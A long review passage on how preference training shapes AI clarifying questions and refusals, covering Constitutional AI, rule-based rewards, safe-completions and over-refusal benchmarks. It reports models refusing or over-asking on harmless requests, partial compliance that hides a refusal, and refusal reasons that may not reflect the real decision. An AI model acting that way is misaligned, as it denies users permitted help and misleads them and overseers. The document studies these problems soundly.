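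Software is a hard test of clarifying questions because a request can leave out many things, and an objective one because programs can check the finished code. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to question a user about a bug report before a separate coding agent starts work. They first removed different kinds of information from 700 reports and measured how much worse the agent did without each kind. Error messages seemed to matter most, but the differences were too uncertain for a firm ranking. They then rewarded sets of questions for four equally weighted properties. The questions should not ask for anything already in the report, should not be generic or repetitive, should be answerable by the user, and should concern the kinds of information that had mattered most.

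On 250 bug reports with information missing, the coding agent solved 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% when it had the full report. It solved 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three reports. CLARITI achieved this roughly equal result with an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, which would save a busy developer time.

The reward for answerable questions looks vital, because success fell to 24.4% without it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. Something else probably also went wrong in the version without this reward, because the share of answerable questions only fell from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano, with a share of 33.9%, still helped the agent solve 29.6% of the reports.

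Training can also reward how good a question looks, regardless of its results. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate questions for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity, and gave no reward for completing the user's task. Success on simulated travel and restaurant bookings still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. The result may not carry over to requests with no standard form. A booking needs a known set of details, so a good question is fairly easy to recognise, and the researchers built the training conversations from the same collection as the test.

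### Asking too much

A reward for good questions can easily become a reward for questions in general. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, tried to prevent this by paying for questions only if the final answer is right, and paying less for each extra one. If a correct answer earns S, the reward for a correct answer after n questions is

$$S + S\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}\cdot H$$

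where N is the maximum number of questions and H is a judge's rating of their helpfulness, from 0 to 1. A correct answer with no questions earns S. With N at 5, one very helpful question doubles that, three raise it by half, and five add nothing. The formula does discourage long interrogations. But a correct answer after one question never earns less than a correct answer without any, even if the request was perfectly clear, so the model's restraint depends on a judge who gives needless questions a rating of zero. Chen and colleagues trained on requests that were ambiguous from the start, where this flaw would rarely show. Their model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 15.2% to 32.7%. STaR-GATE, which its makers had designed for open-ended requests, solved only 1.8% of the same problems.

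AskBench has a related weakness. Every training request was missing something or contained a false claim, so training included no cases in which the model should answer at once. On a separate set of tasks, the model answered all the clear ones without asking anything before this training, but only 62.5% of them after training on missing information and 50% after training on false claims. (All the reported figures are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been only eight clear tasks.) In 46.3% of conversations that contained false claims, the version trained on such claims also kept asking questions after it had dealt with every item on the list. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a secondary matter of efficiency that developers can tune, but it may matter more to a user who has already explained everything.

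Over-asking matters more when clear requests are common. CIGAsk asked about 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones, but only about 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, roughly three in five of the requests the model asked about were clear. The proportion of clear requests in ordinary chat might be higher or lower, and a developer would need to know it before choosing the size of the bonus.

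The most direct remedy is to subtract a little reward for each question. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) does this in a shopping game where a customer refers to one of several items, as in "What size is that jacket?" The model earns 1 for identifying the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks about brand, price, position and so on. With these rewards, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of being right by more than five percentage points.

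Before training on this task, a Qwen model asked something on 51.9% of requests that needed no question and asked nothing on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Few of its questions were attempts to clarify, and many were offers to add an item to the cart. Training it to imitate an ideal questioner raised its average reward from 0.486 to 0.938. Further training with GRPO, on a reward that penalizes questions, brought no improvement, and in one of the five runs the model mostly stopped asking a second question when it needed one. GRPO gives the whole conversation a single advantage, so a wasted question gets as much credit as the useful one before it.

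The researchers did better by leaving the writing model unchanged and training a small separate component to choose between its proposed question and its proposed answer. This approach reached 0.940, and nearly all of the component's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was still possible. That rule is easy to learn in the game because the model receives a list of the possible items, which has only one entry when the request is clear. A chat model doesn't receive a list of everything a user might mean by "fix this".

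### From simulated users to real ones

The users in all these experiments were language models or scripts, and most were unusually helpful. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's customer always answered exactly what the model asked, and the simulated users for DialogGRPO and CIGAsk were similarly cooperative. Real people may give half an answer, change their minds, or ignore the question and repeat the request. A model trained on perfect replies will overestimate q, the chance of success after asking, and so will tend to ask when it shouldn't. CLARITI's simulated user was stricter. It could supply only what was in the original bug report, and even after training, nearly two-thirds of the model's questions asked for information the report didn't contain.

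Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to help users describe a picture for an image generator, and tested their method on people. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. They rewarded the model for the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. The reward did not score the wording of questions. It also included no penalty for asking them, because the model always asked one question per missing detail until it had covered them all or the user stopped replying.

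With a patient simulated user, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the missing details and the untrained one 27.7%. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%. This second comparison, which most of the other work lacks, rules out the explanation that training simply taught the model to guess better. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This version did slightly worse than the first, even with impatient users.

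In the study with people, 76 participants completed 456 sessions, some with the trained model and some with the untrained one. Each participant saw a target photograph, wrote a request in their own words, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they liked. The trained model's images matched the target significantly better, after significantly fewer questions and in less time overall. This is the best evidence here that a reward learned from simulated users can produce questions real people find worth answering. The task was easy in one respect, because participants had the picture in front of them and so always knew what they wanted.

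The participants also decided when the questions ended. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained models decide this in simulation, the models stopped too soon. They asked 0.5 to 4.8 fewer questions on average than when the number was fixed, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

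## How did refusals come to include an explanation?

Single-turn labels work better for refusals than for clarifying questions, but the form of a refusal depends heavily on which reply developers ask judges to choose. In its early work, Anthropic asked judges to choose the worse reply.

### Choosing the more harmful reply

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they red-teamed the model, trying to provoke it into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The conversation then continued from that reply. This design suited the researchers' aim of finding out how far a user could push the model.

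A reward model can still learn from such labels, because the reply the crowdworker did not pick counts as the better one. If one reply explains how to get into a neighbour's wireless network and the other is "I can't answer that", the crowdworker picks the instructions as more harmful, and the reward model learns that refusing is better. If both replies refuse, one flatly and the other with a reason and an offer of help, neither is harmful, so the crowdworker has little basis for choosing. Bai and colleagues also dropped comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest level of preference. The reward model would therefore learn clearly that refusing is better than complying, but learn little about which refusal is best.

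Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the data also had no examples of a good refusal developing over several turns. About 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons used replies from the project's first model, which had no preference training, while 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came from later, better systems.

A model could probably score very well on harmful requests just by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that". The trained policy's harmlessness scores ended up at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside their range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any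 displeasure.

The researchers wanted a model, nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem of flat refusals by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This reduced the pressure to refuse flatly but added no examples of better refusals. To collect those, they planned to switch to having crowdworkers choose the best reply. Early attempts at something similar had produced errors, because some people found it confusing to attack the model and reward its defence at the same time.

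### Constitutional AI

Later in 2022, many of the same researchers tried to eliminate evasive replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) blames these replies on the earlier labels, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion as a response to harmful messages. The earlier assistant often declined to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper doesn't explain why the evasion persisted, but a canned refusal earlier in the conversation probably makes another one more likely.

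Their new method used no human labels for harmlessness. It started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer almost anything. In the paper's main example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers tell the model to identify what is harmful about its reply, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then tell it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new version advises against hacking the wifi and gives the invasion of privacy and the risk of legal trouble as reasons. The researchers repeated this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 red-team prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions together with ordinary helpful replies.

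In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model chose between them using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. A reward model was then trained on these AI labels and on human labels for helpfulness, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

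None of the 32 published principles for the two stages explicitly requires a refusal to give its reason, although under two of them the model should address harmful assumptions in the user's message. The explanations probably came mostly from the procedure. The model wrote each revision to replace a full answer, with a statement of what was wrong with that answer in its context. By the second stage, both candidate replies usually engaged with the request, so the judge was comparing two thoughtful replies. The earlier human data had few such comparisons.

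The final model was almost never evasive. When asked for the best career path for a woman, the older model trained on human feedback had replied that it was unable to respond, while the new one suggested following her interests and skills in any field. In cases like this, the new model improved by answering instead of refusing. For requests that a model should decline, crowdworkers judged the new models significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback, without much loss of helpfulness.

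The comparison was uneven. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who tested the models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the older model had learned from labels collected without that instruction. Its ranking for harmlessness fell late in training, even though it became steadily safer on a separate measure of absolute harm. The researchers suspect that testers were marking it down for evasiveness. The new method produced the kind of refusal the researchers now wanted, but they did not test whether human labellers given the new instructions could have achieved the same.

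Some models trained for too long became harsh or used new stock phrases, such as telling people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Some replies also still recommended therapy. One sample reply to a question about whether Asians can be trusted condemns the stereotype, then suggests therapy if the user struggles with such issues. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or condemnatory replies, which seemed to help.

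The researchers also kept the judging model's stated probabilities between 40% and 60%. When the model reasoned before choosing, it ended up almost certain of its choice, and training on those labels led to more extreme replies. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6 and a 60% preference to only 0.4, so with the limit in place the policy gained much less by making its condemnation a little stronger.

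### Scoring the parts of a refusal

A principle about what a wise person would say leaves the judge to decide whether a refusal should apologise and how long it should be. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more exact method from OpenAI. Loose instructions had also caused problems with human labellers. In one experiment, some preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere.

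The researchers broke the behaviour they wanted into propositions, short statements that are either true or false of a reply. Examples are that it contains a brief apology, that it says the model can't comply, and that it criticises the user's morals. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. A weighted sum of these estimates is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

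$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here φ is one of the grader's probabilities and w is its weight. The total is the reward in reinforcement learning.

The ideal reply depends on the type of request. If a user shows signs of wanting to harm themselves, the ideal reply acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. If a user wants advice on committing a crime, the ideal reply is a "hard refusal", containing only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Judgemental language makes a hard refusal unacceptable. Mentioning a law or policy is a lesser fault.

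Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's network, and the model replies with an apology, a refusal, a statement that using the network without permission is illegal, and an offer to explain how to ask for guest access. The grader gives a 95% probability that the reply contains an apology, 98% that it contains a refusal, and only 10% that it contains no additional content. Multiplying these gives about 0.09, the initial probability that the reply is ideal. Scaling the probabilities of all the classes to add up to one might then give a 10% chance that the reply is ideal, 70% that it is acceptable with flaws in style, and 20% that it is unacceptable.

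In one trial, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed content. With these weights, this refusal gets a rule score of 0.10 + 0.23 − 0.07, or about 0.27. The table compares it with three other replies, using invented helpfulness scores and grader probabilities.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total | Total with weights ten times larger |
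|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and flat refusal | 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 9.5 |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 3.3 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −2.9 |
| Working instructions | 2.5 | −1.00 | 1.50 | −7.5 |

With the smaller weights, the instructions still score highest because the helpfulness model gives them such a high score, but with the larger ones, the flat refusal scores highest by a wide margin. The real trials followed the same pattern. On requests that called for a hard refusal, only 2.9% of replies had the ideal form with the smaller weights, compared with 67.5% when the weights were ten times larger. For the main version of the method, the researchers used a program to choose weights that put the better of two replies at least one point ahead wherever possible, which raised the figure to 76.7%.

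Under either set of weights, the refusal with a reason and an alternative ranks second to the flat one. Anthropic had worked to replace "I can't answer that" with an explanation, while Mu and colleagues rewarded refusals very close to "I can't answer that". RLHF can evidently teach either form, so whether a model explains its refusals depends on what the developer asks for. A short refusal leaves little room for lecturing, but it doesn't tell a user with a legitimate purpose what to change in their request.

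In Mu and colleagues' human evaluation, 97.3% of replies from the model trained with rules were free of disallowed content, and the model avoided refusing 97.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. The evaluators were members of the research team, who knew the rules well but didn't know which model had written each reply. The method depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the next largest only 74.8%.

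### What refusals look like in 2026

By 2026, most refusals gave a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 results. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user asked. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% said the model lacked the ability. More than half offered to help with something else, and 39% provided a safer alternative.

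Three older models refused without giving a reason far more often than the rest. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, and two Llama 3.1 models gave none in 77% and 68%. GPT-4o's unexplained refusals match the form that Mu and colleagues rewarded, but that doesn't show that their method produced them. At the other extreme, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the developers intended this or whether it was a side effect of training for something else. They worry that refusals have become more judgemental as they have become more informative. Even in replies about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals described what the user wanted as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a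 non-judgemental attitude. Li and colleagues also think a user could take an expression of concern as an accusation, as when one model responded to a question about how to injure someone by suggesting that the user see a mental health professional.

These conclusions are about wording, and the researchers did not ask users how they felt. Some of the categories are also broad. A refusal is classed as a "negative stance" if it calls the requested act illegal or harmful, which is hard to avoid when explaining why a model won't help with a crime.

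### How users react

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, did ask. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight questions with assigned motives. For example, a participant might ask for some classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to adapt them into something offensive. The participant then read a reply written in advance by GPT-4o and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how frustrating it was. There were five kinds of reply:

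| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information, without details the user could act on and without saying that it is declining |
| Full compliance | Answers completely |

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Of the four kinds of refusal, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings on the positive measures less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explained refusals came next, slightly ahead of redirections, particularly on transparency, and direct refusals did worst. Ratings depended far more on whether a reply matched what the participant expected than on whether their motive was good or bad.

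Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, including GPT-4o as a judge, and found that their preferences differed. The models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was harmful. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why the nine chat models they examined seldom used partial compliance, which they recommend as a design principle.

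That recommendation has a serious weakness, because part of the appeal of partial compliance may be that users don't realise they have received a refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as deliberately vague and say it creates an illusion of compliance. It also comes close to the kind of disguised, weakened answer that Anthropic's constitution rules out. A model could instead give the general information and say what it has left out, but that wasn't one of the five options. Participants liked redirection, the closest option, less than partial compliance. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of the missing refusal.

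The participants were also told to imagine an offensive purpose, and they may not have reacted like people who really have one. Each exchange ended after one reply, so the experiment couldn't show whether an explanation leads people to rephrase, argue or give up. Like the follow-up messages in WildChat, the ratings are a poor guide to whether a model should refuse, but they can help developers choose between kinds of refusal once they have decided what the model should withhold.

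### Does the stated reason explain the decision?

A reason also has to be accurate to help users. If a model says it won't help because the network belongs to someone else, a user who owns the network will expect a different answer after saying so. But crowdworkers, constitutional judges and rule-based graders all score the text of a reply, so a plausible reason can score as high as the real one. In Constitutional AI, many of the explanations came from the model's critiques of its own replies, and Bai and colleagues found that these critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

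*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model that replies without reasoning first has to decide whether to refuse before it produces its first word. If the refusal comes before the reason, the written reason can't have influenced the decision, although the same features of the request may have shaped both.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the effect of changing this order in the training examples. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only how the safety replies were built. They then asked the models harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two columns of figures cover two sets of harmless questions, and the last covers one of the two sets of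 harmful questions.

| Safety replies in training | Harmless questions answered (XSTest) | Harmless questions answered (OKTest) | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |

Adding a reason after a stock refusal did not help the model tell the two kinds of request apart. The model did much better when the reason came first or stood alone, and better still when the reason named the particular act, which raised the XSTest figure to 80%. Kim and Kim argue that stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" teach a model to react to alarming words, while an opening that has to say what is wrong with the request depends more on the request's meaning. However, the model also answered slightly more harmful requests on one of the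 two tests. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would preserve the benefit.

Models that reason before replying could work out their reasons for refusing first. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four such models write five separate chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five final replies from each chain. Replies that followed the same chain were much more consistent about refusing than replies to the same prompt from different chains, so the reasoning did affect the decision. On prompts where the reasoning mattered most, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 usually decided whether to refuse near the start of its reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, decided more gradually. The researchers didn't check whether the reasons these models gave the user matched their reasoning.

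Some indirect evidence suggests that what a model says about a request can be inconsistent with whether it helps. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that few people would defend, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. It excluded cases where the method itself, such as forgery, would justify refusing. The models declined 75.4% of the requests and engaged with the reason the rule was indefensible in 57.5% of cases. If both figures cover the same replies, at least 32.9% of them recognised the problem with the rule and still declined to help.

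Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are decoupled from their moral reasoning. That may be too strong, since a rule can be unjust and still be too risky for the user to break. A more direct test would be to change whatever fact a refusal cites and see whether the model then helps. Zheng and colleagues came close to this by giving nine models the same neutral questions with different motives. The models often answered fully when the motive was benign and refused when it was harmful, so the user's purpose can sometimes be the real reason for a refusal that cites it.

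## How does training set the line between helping and refusing?

A user who asks "How do I get past the password on a router?" may own the router or may want to get onto a neighbour's network, and the message alone doesn't show which. If 95% of the people who send it are owners, the reward can't be different for the other 5%, so training favours whichever reply earns the highest reward on average.

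In this example, full instructions earn a reward of 1 if the user owns the router and −L if the user is an intruder, where L is the penalty for harm. A partial answer, which explains in general how router passwords work, earns 0.6 if the user is the owner and −0.1L if the user is an intruder. A refusal earns 0 in either case. The table shows the average reward for each reply.

| Penalty for harm (L) | Full help | Partial help | Refusal |
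|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 50 | −1.55 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 150 | −6.55 | −0.18 | 0 |

A model that could only help fully or refuse should refuse once L passes 19, because one intruder then outweighs 19 owners. In general, if full help is worth b and the chance of harm is p, refusing scores better when

$$p > \frac{b}{b+L}$$

Adding partial help as an option moves the line a long way. Full instructions now score best only up to a penalty of about 8, and partial help scores best from there until 114, where outright refusal overtakes it. If a refusal that sends owners to the manufacturer's support page earns a reward of 0.2, it overtakes partial help earlier, at 74.

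Preference training rarely specifies how much is at stake in a request. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, an article in an AI newsletter, describes the usual approach. For a request the model shouldn't answer, trainers mark the refusal as preferred and the answer as rejected. For a borderline request, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), they can mark the refusal as rejected. Each pair records only which reply was preferred, so unless the developer weights the pairs, a mistake about routers can count as much as a mistake about nerve gas.

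### Judging the reply instead of the user

OpenAI trained its models up to o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this was by comparing two requests for the same details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 supplied the calculations when the request read like a technical specification, but refused in one sentence when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

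In August 2025, OpenAI introduced an alternative with GPT-5 that sets the line by whether the reply is safe. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives each prompt with the safety policy for its category. It then answers directly, gives general guidance without operational detail (a "safe-completion"), or declines with a brief reason and alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe examples. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and replies from the prompt alone, so it has to recall the policy.

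In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a reply is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

The safety score s is 1 if the reply complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's wellbeing and goals, such as by clearly explaining a refusal or offering a useful alternative. The table applies the formula to the firework request, using invented scores.

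| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures requested | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with a few of the figures | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General explanation only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Flat refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. Mu and colleagues had used a sum a year earlier, so a response with dangerous instructions could still score highest if the rule weights were too small. Multiplying also reverses their preference for flat refusals, which now get almost no reward.

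The second row shows a weakness. Adding a few figures reduces safety somewhat but increases helpfulness slightly more, so the reply that reveals more scores higher. The formula also has no negative rewards, so dangerous instructions score about the same as a useless refusal. If the policy can't predict whether the grader will pass a fully detailed reply, including the detail raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a pass exceeds 60%, because the safe general explanation scores only 0.6. A penalty like L in the first table would discourage the policy from taking that chance, but under this formula only a strict grader can.

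OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Previously, the model refused prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods. But if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should politely decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

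GPT-5's response to the technical version of the firework request left out the figures, gave the reason, and included a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers. Unlike the partially compliant responses that Zheng and colleagues tested on users, it also identified what was left out.

### Did safe-completions work?

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and they also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a model graded the replies. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and by 10 on malicious ones.

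Human reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Safe replies, refusal training | Safe replies, safe-completion training | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

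The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in much besides their safety training. The pair shows a large gain in helpfulness and roughly equal safety. The automatic grader rated the new version slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. The automatic helpfulness scores deserve less weight than the reviewers' choices, because the scoring scale gave flat refusals the lowest mark and gave credit for safety advice and alternatives, which the new reward had trained the model to supply.

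The new models' unsafe replies were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI used the method for all the GPT-5 models, according to their system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the share of safe completions as its main safety measure. On difficult conversations drawn from real use, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, refused fewer harmless ones, and added fewer excessive or judgemental caveats.

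### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal means declining an acceptable request. The first dedicated test, XSTest (2023), has 250 handwritten safe prompts that look unsafe. A later test, OR-Bench, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, the safer ones tended to over-refuse more.

Anthropic's recent models rarely refuse harmless requests on the company's own tests. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for harmful and harmless prompts in seven languages. Anthropic ran each model with and without the standing instructions it uses on claude.ai.

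| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | On claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The weights are the same in both settings, so a few paragraphs of instructions can change which requests a trained model refuses. For Fable 5.1, the instructions removed most of the harmful replies and added about one refusal per 300 harmless requests. The models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than any other model in both settings, but it wasn't the safest in either.

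Refusal rates are higher on ordinary traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports results on 100,000 opening messages from WildChat. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals were probably right, because the collection still contains harmful requests. The three models asked for clarification on only 1.1–1.6% of the messages.

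Models differ widely in how often they refuse biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target protein. A harmless version might concern a human protein and a dual-use one a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts, so Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, here the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at refusing dual-use prompts. J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct,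 but a protein that binds tightly to a toxin might be the start of an antidote.

Some of these refusals may not come from the model's training. Of the Claude refusals, 99.8% had the same recorded reason, which Weidener and colleagues attribute to a small set of standard templates in Anthropic's service. Anthropic also runs separate filters on its most capable public models, but left them out of the tests in the table above. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that with the filters on, roughly 8% of one evaluator's benchmark tasks went to an older model instead of Claude Fable 5, and another evaluator reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Everyday users trigger the filters less often. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch to an older model.

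### Harmless words that trigger refusals

When training causes over-refusal, it may be partly because the model learns to associate refusing with harmless wording that appears in harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" Training the model to refuse this request links refusing to the fraud and also to "create a video" and "can you help me". The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

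Under the payoff formula, even a weak cue can lead a model to refuse. With a penalty of 10, refusing has a higher expected payoff than full help once the chance of harm exceeds about 9%. If the router question contains a phrase that is three times as common in the harmful training examples as in the harmless ones, a model that treats the phrase as evidence would raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 5% to about 14%, and refuse.

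To isolate what triggers refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on refusals of the original requests together with ordinary helpful examples. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before this training and 71.4% after it. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned-up requests loosely, dropping several of the original details, the rate fell to 45.4%. Similarity to the harmful examples therefore accounts for part of the effect, but the model also became more inclined to refuse in general, since it still refused many loosely related requests.

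The researchers also examined a Llama 2 model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text as it passes through the network's layers. They took the state at the last token of each request, from the fifteenth layer onwards, and measured the cosine similarity between ordinary requests and the triggers. Refused requests were closer to their nearest triggers than answered requests were. This fits the explanation but is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to alter the hidden states and check whether the refusals stopped.

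Xue and colleagues found some causal evidence by replacing about 22,000 general-purpose helpful examples in the training data with 248 built from the triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| Helpful examples used in safety training | Ordinary chat requests refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5% | 0% | 86% |
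| 22,000 general examples | 57% | 96% | 1% |
| 248 examples built from triggers | 21% | 1% | 8% |

The general examples are a weak baseline, because the model trained on them refused 96% of school maths problems. The result still suggests that training on a few closely matched contrasts can be more effective than training on thousands of unrelated examples. With reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the matched examples cut refusals on a hard set of harmless prompts from 98% to 57%, but the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 8% to 25%. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a safe reply to a harmful request counted as a failure if it had no such phrase. The real loss of safety may therefore be smaller.

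### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

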